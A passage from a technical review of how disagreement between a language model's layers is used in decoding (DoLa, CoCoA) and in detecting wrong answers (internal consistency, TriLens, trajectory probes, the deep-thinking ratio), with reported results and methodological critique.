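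Yu and colleagues therefore replace the early layer with a pruned copy of the model that skips a few layers but runs to the end. They measured an entropy of 2.27 for a pruned copy, which shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. On open-ended TruthfulQA, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness was 37.3 percent for greedy decoding, 52.6 for DoLa and 79.0 for the pruned contrast. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the three methods scored 67.0, 67.3 and 67.5 percent, so even an informative contrast recovered few additional facts. The large gain on TruthfulQA may be partly due to the researchers' use of questions from that test's validation set to choose which layers to skip.

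Other successors keep the contrast between early and late layers but use it differently. *SLED* treats the difference as an approximate gradient and uses it to adjust the final scores. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a method that extrapolates the trend in token probabilities past the last layer, as if the network had more layers. Both methods assume that moving further in the direction of the later layers brings the prediction closer to the truth.

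### CoCoA and unstable middle layers

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, start from nearly the opposite idea. They hypothesize that the model's middle layers stay stable when it successfully recalls a fact, and that instability there signals an invented answer. Their decoder, CoCoA (Confusion and Consistency Aware), penalizes candidates that show this instability.

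It uses greedy decoding until at least one other token has 30 percent or more of the top token's probability. From each such token the model then writes a short continuation, or span. For every layer j, CoCoA averages the state vectors of the span's tokens into one vector Hⱼ, and computes one of two disagreement scores:

consecutive-layer score = (1/N) Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ⁻¹ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, Hⱼ₊₁)]

final-layer score = (1/N) Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, H_L)]

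The consecutive-layer score measures how much the state's direction changes from one middle layer to the next. The final-layer score measures how far the middle layers' states are from the state at the last layer, L. The N middle layers run from layer m, a third of the way through the network, to layer n, two thirds of the way through. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 10 to 21.

In the main version of CoCoA, the decoder chooses the span S with the highest value of

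log P(S) · [1 + α · D(S)]

where P is the span's probability, D one of the two disagreement scores and α the strength of the penalty. Suppose one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.40, and another has −2.1 and 0.10. With α = 1, their values are −2.80 and −2.31, so CoCoA chooses the second span even though the first is more probable.

The table shows truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on open-ended TruthfulQA, in percent.

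| Model | Greedy | DoLa | CoCoA, consecutive layers | CoCoA, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.81 | 44.10 | 50.20 | 49.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.90 | 48.70 | 53.41 | 52.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.55 | 32.09 | 42.33 | 44.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 42.69 | 27.51 | 40.23 | 39.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 52.15 | 34.28 | 51.88 | 51.62 |

On Llama-3-8B, CoCoA scored 12.39 points higher than greedy decoding and 1.57 points higher than the best competing method, DeCoRe, which contrasts the model with a copy that has some attention heads switched off. On the two larger Qwen models, CoCoA did slightly worse than greedy decoding.

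DoLa performed much worse on all three Qwen models. On the 14B model, it raised the share of "I have no comment" answers from 22.5 to 54.5 percent, but in the original study it reduced such answers on every LLaMA model. The same contrast can therefore make a model answer more or less often, depending on the model.

Part of CoCoA's gain does not come from disagreement between layers. With α = 0, which removes the disagreement penalty, the method only compares the probabilities of whole spans, and it scored 42.24 on Llama-3-8B. The penalty added 7.96 of the 12.39 points gained. Its effect depended on which layers it covered. In a test of several ranges, layers 10 to 21 (the middle third) scored 48.14, narrower ranges scored 45.07 to 45.92, and all layers together scored 42.79, barely more than without the penalty. The researchers compared these ranges on TruthfulQA itself, so the advantage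 of the middle third may be smaller on other questions.

CoCoA also improved results on some tasks that don't involve common misconceptions. On short Python programming problems, it raised the share of correct solutions from 32 to 40 percent, while DoLa reduced it to 14 percent. The gain on GSM8K was only 1.2 points.

### Whether both methods can be right

DoLa's premise leads one to expect large changes between layers when a model retrieves a fact, and CoCoA's hypothesis leads one to expect stability. The two can be compatible because they concern different measurements:

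| | DoLa | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | An early layer from a range chosen for each task, against the final one | The middle third, against each other or the final layer |
| Quantity | JSD between predictions | Cosine distance between states |
| Use | Changes the token scores at one position | Chooses between several continuations |

A model might represent "Canberra" steadily throughout its middle layers but assign the word a high probability only near the final layer. CoCoA's consecutive-layer score would then be low and DoLa's JSD high, and both would be correct. The reverse is also possible, since a state can change direction without changing the prediction.

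The final-layer score is harder to reconcile with DoLa, because it penalizes distance between the middle of the network and its end. If correct facts emerged mainly through large late changes, the score should often penalize the correct answer. Yet it worked almost as well as the consecutive-layer score on Llama-3-8B. Subbalakshmi and colleagues compare the answers that the two methods produce, but they don't test this directly by measuring both kinds of disagreement on the same answers.

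Neither DoLa nor CoCoA depends on disagreement being a measure of uncertainty. DoLa uses JSD only to choose the layer with the largest value, even if that value is 0.01 bits, so it doesn't show whether a similar divergence can detect errors. CoCoA comes closer to showing that disagreement measures uncertainty, because adding disagreement to the span's log-probability led to better choices than the log-probability alone. This resembles the second test, which checks whether a score adds to final-layer confidence, but CoCoA compares several answers to one question, while an uncertainty score has to be comparable across questions.

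Subbalakshmi and colleagues report that the combined score differed significantly between correct and hallucinated answers to the same questions. But that score includes the log-probability, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of disagreement.

A disagreement score can improve decoding and still fail as a measure of uncertainty. For example, a model's greedy answers to two questions could both have a score of 0.3. On the first question, the greedy answer is correct and the alternative, with a score of 0.5, is wrong. On the second, the greedy answer is wrong and the alternative, with a score of 0.1, is correct. Choosing the answer with the lower score gets both questions right, but the greedy answers' scores can't show which of them is wrong because they are the same.

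Conversely, if a model has learned nothing about a topic, all its candidate answers may be equally unstable. The penalty then doesn't change their ranking, even though the high disagreement would be a useful warning.

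## Layer disagreement as an error detector in language models

DoLa and CoCoA use the layers to choose an answer, whereas an error detector estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong without changing it. The weakest claim that experiments with such detectors can support is that a language model's layers contain information about its errors. A stronger claim is that this information is in the disagreement between layers, rather than in the state or confidence of any one layer. The strongest is that the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. A detector that finds errors by reading every layer establishes only the weakest claim, because its success may come mostly from a single layer, possibly the last.

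### Counting the layers that agree

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, proposed a score that needs no training. They use the logit lens to read a top answer from each layer of a network with L layers, and compute

internal consistency = (number of intermediate layers whose top answer matches the final one) / (L − 1)

In the Canberra example, layers 2 and 4 match the final answer and layers 1 and 3 don't, so the score is 0.5.

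The researchers tested two Llama-2 models and two models from Mistral on true-or-false questions. The questions covered reading comprehension, logical deduction and CoinFlip, a task that involves tracking which side of a coin faces up after a series of flips. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

The raw probabilities were badly skewed. On one of the deduction tasks, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90 percent whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each layer, at the median probability it gave "True" across all questions. This makes every layer answer "True" half the time, which suits a test set in which half the statements are true. A system that receives questions one at a time, with an unknown share of true statements, would need another way to set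 its thresholds.

Wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency than right ones. However, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and lowered consistency, so it is misleading to compare prompting methods by this score. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to work out whether an invented creature called Polly is "amenable". The correct line of reasoning ended with a consistency of 0.875. Another used a rule that wasn't in the question, and its wrong answer had a consistency of 0.656. About two thirds of the layers therefore agreed with the wrong answer, although it was the least consistent of the sampled attempts.

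Xie and colleagues then used the score to combine 40 attempts at reasoning through the same question, weighting each attempt's vote in proportion to its internal consistency. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. The fourth column gives the results when votes are weighted by the gap between the final layer's two highest probabilities, a form of final-layer confidence.

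| Model | One answer | Majority of 40 | Weighted by final-layer gap | Weighted by internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

The paper reports improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but those figures compare the last column with a single answer, and much of that gain comes from taking 40 attempts. Compared with votes weighted by the final layer, internal consistency added 0.2 to 1.2 points. With a different prompting method that splits each question into simpler ones, it was 0.7 points better on Llama-2-7B and 0.1 to 0.4 points worse on the other three models. The gain over final-layer confidence, which is what the second test measures, is therefore small and unreliable.

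Some layers were more useful than others. When the researchers learned a weight for each layer from 500 held-out questions per dataset, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose by another 0.5 to 1.4 points. Weights learned on one deduction task worked about as well on the other datasets. The researchers did not train the final-layer score in this way, so the comparison favours the weighted layers. The version of CoinFlip they describe has only 500 questions in total, so it is also unclear which ones they held out.

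### Prediction depth on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues looked for differences between right and wrong answers on a wider range of questions. They used 11 multiple-choice datasets and five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They decoded each layer's prediction with the tuned lens, which avoids some of the distortions that Xie and colleagues had to correct.

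When the probability of the model's final answer was averaged at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers, the two curves had nearly the same shape. In each model, both rose abruptly at about the same layers. After the rise, the curve for wrong answers stayed somewhat lower, but final-layer confidence already shows that difference.

Averages can hide disagreement on individual questions. If the chosen answer loses probability at layer 15 on one question and at layer 20 on another, the average over hundreds of questions may still be a smooth curve. The researchers' other analysis avoids this problem by correlating errors with prediction depth, question by question. There are 85 combinations of model and dataset because some datasets appear in more than one version, for example with and without a supporting passage.

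The correlation was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations and negative in four. It exceeded 0.3 in 27 of them, and the median was about 0.25. (The paper's text gives 80 percent of the correlations as below 0.3 and 97 percent as above zero, but its table gives 68 and 95 percent.) If right and wrong answers are equally common and depth follows a bell curve of the same width for each, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, which is better than guessing but weak.

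The signal also varied a lot across models and datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.48 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct but 0.10 for Mistral-Nemo, a larger model. On BoolQ without the supporting passages, it was −0.17 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so that model settled slightly earlier on its wrong answers.

In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on the datasets where the model did better. Kim and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty, although the two largest models showed no significant trend. Where this trend holds, depth would separate right from wrong answers least well on the subjects a model knows least about, which is where error detection would be most useful.

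Kim and colleagues didn't compare questions with the same final-layer confidence, so depth may add little to it, as with the image classifiers.

### Confidence in the last few layers

In their September 2026 study of steering, Liu and colleagues measured how confident each layer was in its own top token, using the score

gₗ = (w · zₗ)² / ‖zₗ‖²

Here zₗ is the layer's state after the model's final rescaling, and w is the row of the output matrix for the layer's top token. The score is high when the state points in nearly the same direction as w. It involves no comparison between layers, so if layer 30 strongly favoured Sydney and layer 31 strongly favoured Canberra, both could have high scores.

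The study reports the AUROC for the last three layers of three models on four sets of reasoning questions. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set, it was 0.67 for the final layer, 0.65 for the second-to-last and 0.61 for the third-to-last. The final layer did best in nine combinations. In two of the others, both mathematics tasks with Qwen-2.5-14B, the second-to-last layer was ahead by 0.02 to 0.03. In the remaining one, all three layers were close to chance.

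Liu and colleagues use the score to change the model's answers. While the model writes, they shift the states of several late layers slightly in the direction that raises the score. With Llama-3.2-1B, this increased accuracy by 2.6 points over all questions, and by 14.4 points on the 5 percent with the lowest confidence. They note that the method can reinforce wrong answers that the model is confident in. The experiments show that information about errors is present before the final layer, but they are not evidence that disagreement between layers reveals it.

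### Divergence compared with entropy

TriLens, a detector developed by Yang and colleagues, applies the logit lens separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at each layer, and records the entropy of each resulting token distribution. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 96 numbers per answer. A small neural network trained on labelled examples then uses these numbers to classify answers as right or wrong.

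The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the JSD between each layer's prediction and the final layer's, which is the quantity DoLa uses. They used up to 10,000 answers from each of four question sets, half of them correct, and kept a fifth for testing. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3-8B.

| Questions | JSD to final layer | Residual-stream entropy | All three entropies | Three entropies and JSD |
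|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

Layer disagreement detected errors well by itself, but the three entropies did better on every set, and adding JSD to them raised the average by less than 0.001. The comparison isn't quite even, because TriLens uses three numbers from each layer and the JSD detector uses one. Comparing JSD with residual-stream entropy is fairer, since both give one number per layer and are computed from the same predictions. Residual-stream entropy did better on three sets and slightly worse on TriviaQA.

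TriviaQA is the only one of the four datasets in which the model has to answer from memory, without a passage to read. Disagreement may be most useful there, but a lead of 0.014 on one model is weak evidence. In separate control experiments, the full TriLens detector scored only 0.838 on HaluEval with the same model, so a difference of one or two hundredths between experiments means little.

The entropies also reflect disagreement indirectly. If layer 10 spreads its probability over thousands of tokens and the final layer puts nearly all of it on one, the difference in entropy shows that their predictions differ. If each layer puts nearly all its probability on a single token, only JSD shows whether those tokens differ. The gain from adding JSD was negligible, which suggests that confident contradictions between layers were rare or did not help to identify errors.

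Disagreement inside a layer added just as little. The researchers measured the JSD between the readings from each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. Layer predictions could miss this form of conflict. Including the JSD changed the AUROC by 0.001 on average and by at most 0.006.

JSD was least useful on HaluEval. Yang and colleagues explain that the intermediate layers had usually already converged on the final prediction, so JSD was close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

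Combining information from several layers helped much more on questions about a given text than on recall from memory. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most informative single layer was the last or second-to-last in all three models tested. The entropy of Llama-3-8B's last layer alone reached 0.834 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.854 for the residual-stream entropies of all 32 layers. On SQuAD2, which tests reading comprehension, the same model's best single layer reached only 0.754, and combining the layers raised this to 0.898.

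The paper's baselines understate how informative the model's output is. On TriviaQA, two standard scores computed from Llama-3-8B's output, perplexity and average entropy, reached 0.709 and 0.593. The last layer's entropy, as TriLens measures it, reached 0.834, so part of TriLens's lead over these baselines comes from how it measures the last layer.

### Supplied and self-generated answers

In the TriLens study, researchers gave the model a question together with a ready-made answer, right or wrong, and recorded its internal states as it processed the text, so TriLens was not detecting mistakes that the model itself had made.

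A detector could do very well on supplied answers and still miss the errors that models make in use. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If someone supplies the answer "Sydney", the model's layers may show a conflict between the text and the stored fact. Yang and colleagues describe this mechanism, suggesting that the feed-forward layers may recall the correct answer when the supplied token is wrong. But if the model writes "Sydney" by itself, it may never have learned the right answer, in which case there is no stored fact to conflict with "Sydney".

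Answers supplied by a test can be too easy to classify for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a detector with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and attributes the result to the way the test supplies its answers. Another of its detectors, which uses pairwise differences between the states of four layers, had an AUROC of 0.671 on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-32B.

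*PARALLAX* also describes a useful control for claims about disagreement, which is to train a second detector on the layers' states without the differences between them. The differences can be calculated from the states, so they add no information. If a detector does better with the differences, it is because they present the same information in a more convenient form.

### The path of the feed-forward updates

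Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test on models' own answers in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. They tried to predict whether a model's preferred option was wrong, using nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

Their detector follows the feed-forward outputs mₗ, adding them up layer by layer:

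sₗ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₗ

The sums trace a path, and 11 features, two of them numerically identical, describe its shape at every layer. Some measure the size of each update. Others measure whether an update points in the same direction as the one before, whether it opposes the sum so far, or how close the sum is to its final direction. One feature, coherence, divides the length of the sum by the total length of the updates. For example, the updates (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Their total length is 7, so the coherence is 5/7, or about 0.71. Coherence is 1 when both updates point in the same direction and 0 when they cancel.

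A simple classifier takes as inputs these features, the final-layer confidence, and the product of the confidence and each feature. Including the products lets the classifier give more weight to a sharp turn when the model is confident.

The researchers measure success by AURC, the area under the curve of error rate against share of questions answered. To compute it, they rank the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the first k answers for every k from 1 to n, and average:

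AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (errors among the k most confident answers) / k

In the earlier example, the four answers were right, wrong, right and wrong, in order of increasing disagreement. The error rates among the first one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and their average, the AURC, is 0.33. A perfect ranking would put both right answers first and give 0.21. Lower is better, but the best possible value depends on how many answers are wrong, and a random ranking gives the overall error rate on average. A model that makes many errors therefore leaves more room for a large reduction in AURC.

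The full detector had a lower AURC than final-layer confidence in 41 of the 45 model-dataset combinations. The table shows five of them, with AURC multiplied by 100. HaluSum tests summaries, CosmosQA reading comprehension, and MMLU general knowledge. The last column gives the results for a larger classifier trained on the complete states of all layers.

| Model and questions | Final-layer confidence | Path features only | Both | States of all layers |
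|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 26.5 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MMLU | 11.6 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CosmosQA | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The first row has the largest improvement, 21.8 points. Gains tended to be larger where confidence had performed worse (rank correlation 0.78). On CosmosQA, where confidence already had a low AURC, results ranged from 0.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Small changes in points can still be proportionally large. For example, the AURC of Qwen2.5-72B on that dataset fell from 1.85 to 1.06.

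The path features alone did better than final-layer confidence in 35 of the 45 combinations. In the second row of the table, each signal alone gives an AURC of about 26, and combining them lowers it to 22.7, so each contains information the other lacks.

Eusebi and colleagues also grouped answers by final-layer confidence and measured AUROC within each group. In all but the most confident group, confidence alone was close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6, as expected when answers have similar confidence. The detector did better in nearly every group. This is the most direct evidence on the second test from these language-model studies, and it shows that a model's internal processing can add information beyond final-layer confidence.

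It is less clear that disagreement between layers is responsible. Some features, such as opposition to the running sum, resemble disagreement, but they compare updates rather than predictions and leave out attention. Other features only describe how much each layer contributes. The study also lacks a classifier trained on the final layer's state alone. Without this control, it is unclear whether the path through the layers adds anything to what a classifier could learn from the final state, because the baseline, final-layer confidence, was not trained on labelled errors.

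The features also do not relate to error in a consistent way. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, answers whose path aligned with its endpoint early were less likely to be wrong, as a theory based on disagreement would predict. But the paper also compares a right and a wrong MMLU answer by the same model, each with a confidence of about 0.97. The wrong answer's path had aligned with its final direction in the early layers and was unusually straight later on, while the right answer's path showed no such early alignment. In this single pair, the error came with less disagreement between layers.

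### Uncertainty directions in the middle layers

If the final layer gives the clearest signal, as in the steering study, it is surprising that other researchers find the best information about errors halfway through the network. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, let models answer questions from 16 datasets, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained a linear classifier on the state after every layer. The classifier computes

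uₗ · hₗ + bₗ

and predicts an error if the result is positive. The vector uₗ is a direction in the layer's coordinates that separates right from wrong answers.

The most useful layers were usually between half and three quarters of the way through the model. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, layer 17 did best on average. The two studies are compatible because they read the layers differently. Liu and colleagues use the model's own output matrix, which suits the last layer best, while Cohen and colleagues train a new classifier for each layer. Like an exit head, such a classifier can pick up information that later layers don't use. Xie and colleagues similarly found that, on a deduction task, classifiers trained to recognize the correct answer did better on the middle layers of Llama-2-7B than on the late ones.

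The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers ranged from 44 to 89 percent across models and datasets. They compare these figures with a 50 percent baseline for guessing, which is appropriate only if the model gets half the questions right. If the model gets 80 percent wrong, a useless classifier that always predicts an error is 80 percent accurate. Cohen and colleagues don't compare their classifiers with final-layer confidence.

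Larger models weren't clearly better. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average accuracy. Training models to follow instructions had more effect than size did, raising accuracy and moving the best layer earlier in the network.

Each of these classifiers works on one layer, so their success is evidence that layers contain information about errors, but it doesn't show whether disagreement between layers does too. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) combines several layers with a method called LayerMix, which trains a separate classifier on each layer in a selected range and averages their outputs with equal weights. The averaging is meant to reduce noise, and the method doesn't use the spread between the outputs.

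### Transfer between datasets

All the trained detectors need examples that someone has labelled right or wrong. Engineers can apply a deep ensemble's disagreement score to new kinds of questions without any such examples. A trained detector could replace that score for new kinds of questions only if what it learned on one dataset also held on others.

Cohen and colleagues found that a direction learned on one dataset usually worked there but performed at nearly chance on the others. Directions from different datasets were almost at right angles to each other. Some similar tasks were exceptions. Directions learned on any of three sets of mathematics problems helped on the other two, and there was some transfer among sets of factual questions. Directions also transferred better in instruction-trained models.

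*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used supplied pairs of right and wrong answers and likewise found directions at right angles across datasets. It suggests that different types of error have different geometry. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each model and task. When they left one dataset out of training, the detector outperformed final-layer confidence in only some cases.

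TriLens did much better. Its average AUROC was 0.848 when it was trained on one question set and tested on another, compared with 0.907 when the training and test questions came from the same set. Two competing detectors reached 0.738 and 0.678 on new sets. TriLens may have done better because entropy has the same meaning across topics, whereas a direction in a layer's coordinates can be specific to one topic. But all four question sets in this test used supplied answers, so the detector may also have learned to recognize supplied errors in general. Testing it on answers the model writes itself would help separate these explanations.

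Untrained scores such as internal consistency and prediction depth avoid the need for labels, but the evidence for them is weaker.

### Errors are not the same as epistemic uncertainty

None of these results show that the signal is epistemic. Kim and colleagues define wrong answers as cases of higher epistemic uncertainty. Eusebi and colleagues use multiple-choice questions because they think a fixed list of options removes the uncertainty that comes from having many acceptable ways to answer, leaving the uncertainty that comes from gaps in factual knowledge.

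A fixed list of options removes that source of ambiguity, but other causes of error remain. The question may be unclear, or its official answer may be wrong. The model may have learned the relevant facts but make a mistake in the reasoning, or it may be biased towards option A. More training data on the topic would not necessarily fix any of these. A model can also guess correctly about something it hasn't learned, and the label then records high epistemic uncertainty as low.

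The fourth test checks whether a score falls with relevant training data but is unaffected by randomness in the outcomes. This requires different experiments. Despite its name, CoinFlip doesn't provide random outcomes, because the question states every flip, which determines the answer. Kim and colleagues mention aleatoric uncertainty as a subject for future work.

A search up to early December 2026 also found no study that measures both layer disagreement and disagreement among separately trained language models on the same questions, although this comparison is central to the argument from ensembles to layers. In the closest work, TriLens and its competitors read the layers of single models, while *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures the spread of real ensembles without reading their layers.

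Such a study could use small models to limit the compute needed for training. The ensembles in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* include a family of small models that predict text one character at a time. Researchers could compute two JSDs for each prediction by such an ensemble, one across the layers of a single member and one across the final outputs of all members. If the two were positively correlated among predictions with the same final-layer confidence, that would be some evidence that layer disagreement can substitute for ensemble disagreement. If the correlation disappeared when confidence was held equal, layer disagreement would only reflect information already available from the final output.

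## Correct answers that settle late

Evidence on whether answers with more disagreement between early and late layers are wrong more often is mixed, which suggests that such disagreement does not always mean doubt. Kim and colleagues found a weak tendency for multiple-choice answers with more disagreement to be wrong more often. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in long written reasoning, where attempts with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right.

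### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues treat late settling as a sign of effort. They call a token a "deep-thinking token" if its JSD to the final layer first drops to 0.5 bits or less in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. In gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the model's full response, including its reasoning.

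In one gpt-oss-120B answer, words like "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. After the model first wrote the result "13", repetitions of it gradually settled earlier.

The researchers tested eight model variants: gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each at three levels of reasoning effort, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, the researchers sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five equal groups and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They repeated this with other scores in place of the ratio.

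| Score | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (distance of the final prediction from a uniform one) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy of the final prediction | 0.571 |
| Log-probability of the written tokens | 0.527 |
| Length of the answer | −0.594 |

The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, where the correlation was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for gpt-oss-20B at medium effort.

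The ratio had a higher average correlation than self-certainty, the best confidence score, but nearly all of the difference comes from two combinations in which self-certainty had a correlation of about −0.5. The ratio had a higher correlation than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations. Preferring shorter answers did better than the ratio in 12 of the 32.

### From groups to single answers

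A high correlation over five groups doesn't mean the ratio can identify individual wrong answers. Suppose the groups, in order of increasing ratio, have accuracies of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 percent. The correlation between group number and accuracy is 1, but ranking individual answers by group gives an AUROC of only 0.52. Accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent also give a correlation of 1, but an AUROC of 0.67.

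Correlations over only five groups also vary widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for a score unrelated to accuracy. An average of 0.687 over 32 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.08 between two scores is hard to interpret.

Correlations for single answers can be much lower. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 between a token-confidence score and accuracy in five reasoning models. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a model's states between reasoning steps to predict whether its answer would be correct. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.765 with logit-lens features, such as entropy and top probability, and 0.852 with features describing how the states changed from step to step. These papers test other scores, and the deep-thinking ratio still needs the same kind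 of test on single answers.

Each group also mixes answers to different questions. If easy questions produce higher ratios, the ratio will correlate with accuracy even if it is no higher for correct answers than for incorrect answers to the same question.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. The model starts 48 answers, and the system stops the half with the lowest ratios after 50 tokens, then takes a vote among the rest. Compared with a vote among all 48, this used about half as many tokens, and accuracy was 0 to 3.4 percentage points higher across two models and four benchmarks. On a competition with 30 questions, 3.4 points is about one question. Selecting answers by self-certainty over the same 50 tokens did worse in seven of the eight comparisons.

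This is better evidence that the ratio contains useful information, but it covers only the start of an attempt. Fifty tokens are often only enough to start restating the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that correct final answers settle late.

### Length, token types and the missing rescaling

The ratio depends on answer length, which is its denominator. Chen and colleagues show two attempts by gpt-oss-120B at one geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, and the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent. The wrong attempt therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one.

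When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort, its accuracy rose and its ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn that ratios may not be comparable across models or settings.

Length can also correlate with errors without causing them. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in a small Qwen3 model. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers compared only answers that followed the same plan. Harder attempts were longer and more often wrong. A similar comparison could show whether the deep-thinking ratio still predicts accuracy among answers that follow the same plan.

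The type of token matters too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counted how often layers of Llama 3.1 8B corrected one another over 79,000 tokens. Corrections were most frequent on numbers, dates, punctuation and formatting, and least frequent on common English words. If 40 percent of mathematical symbols and 10 percent of ordinary words settled late, an answer with 30 percent symbols would have a ratio of 19.0 percent, and one with 13 percent symbols would have a ratio of 13.9 percent. These rates are invented, but they reproduce both ratios from the geometry problem with no difference between the two answers in effort per symbol or per word.

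The paper's formula multiplies intermediate states by the output matrix without the rescaling that models apply before their output. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that state vectors in Qwen3 models stay relatively short until about the last quarter of the layers and then grow sharply. Without rescaling, a short vector gives small scores and an almost uniform prediction.

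For example, suppose the final layer gives one token a score of 12 and 50,000 others a score of 0, so the first token has a probability of 76 percent. An earlier state that points in the same direction but is a quarter as long gives scores of 3 and 0, and the token's probability is 0.04 percent. The JSD between the two predictions is 0.56 bits, which is above the threshold. Rescaling the earlier state to the final state's length would reduce the JSD to zero. The token could therefore count as deep-thinking because the state's length grew late, even though both layers ranked it first.

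Chen and colleagues may have included the rescaling in their experiments even though their formula omits it. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, give the same formula but later say that they rescaled. If Chen and colleagues did not rescale, the ratio could still predict accuracy, but partly through the growth of the vectors. Zhang and colleagues found longer vectors when models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

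The choice of distance measure also affects the result. On HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-120B's correlation was 0.895 with JSD and 0.172 with cosine distance, which ignores vector length. On AIME 2025, KL divergence gave a correlation of −0.698, compared with 0.869 for JSD. The researchers used the same threshold of 0.5 for all three measures despite their different scales, so the threshold may explain part of these differences.

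### Follow-up studies

Yauw and colleagues identified deep-thinking tokens, with rescaling, for three smaller models on mathematics, code, logic and common-sense questions. They used a stricter rule that requires the JSD to stay below 0.5 at every later layer. Between 46 and 76 percent of all tokens counted as deep, and most of these were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each deep token marks a difficult step.

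They also identified tokens whose final states had the strongest statistical link to the correct answer. On average, 82 percent of these were deep, only modestly above the share among all tokens. They didn't test whether the ratio predicts accuracy.

Late settling is common in other models too. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used prediction depth and a rescaled logit lens on six open models. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33 percent in base Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B. The Llama model had fallen into repetitive loops, and one of its 2,048-token texts contained only 45 different tokens. The loops may have lowered its share if repeated text settles earlier, as "13" did in Chen and colleagues' example. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) found that many of the 34,998 tokens written by an audio language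 model settled only at the last layer.

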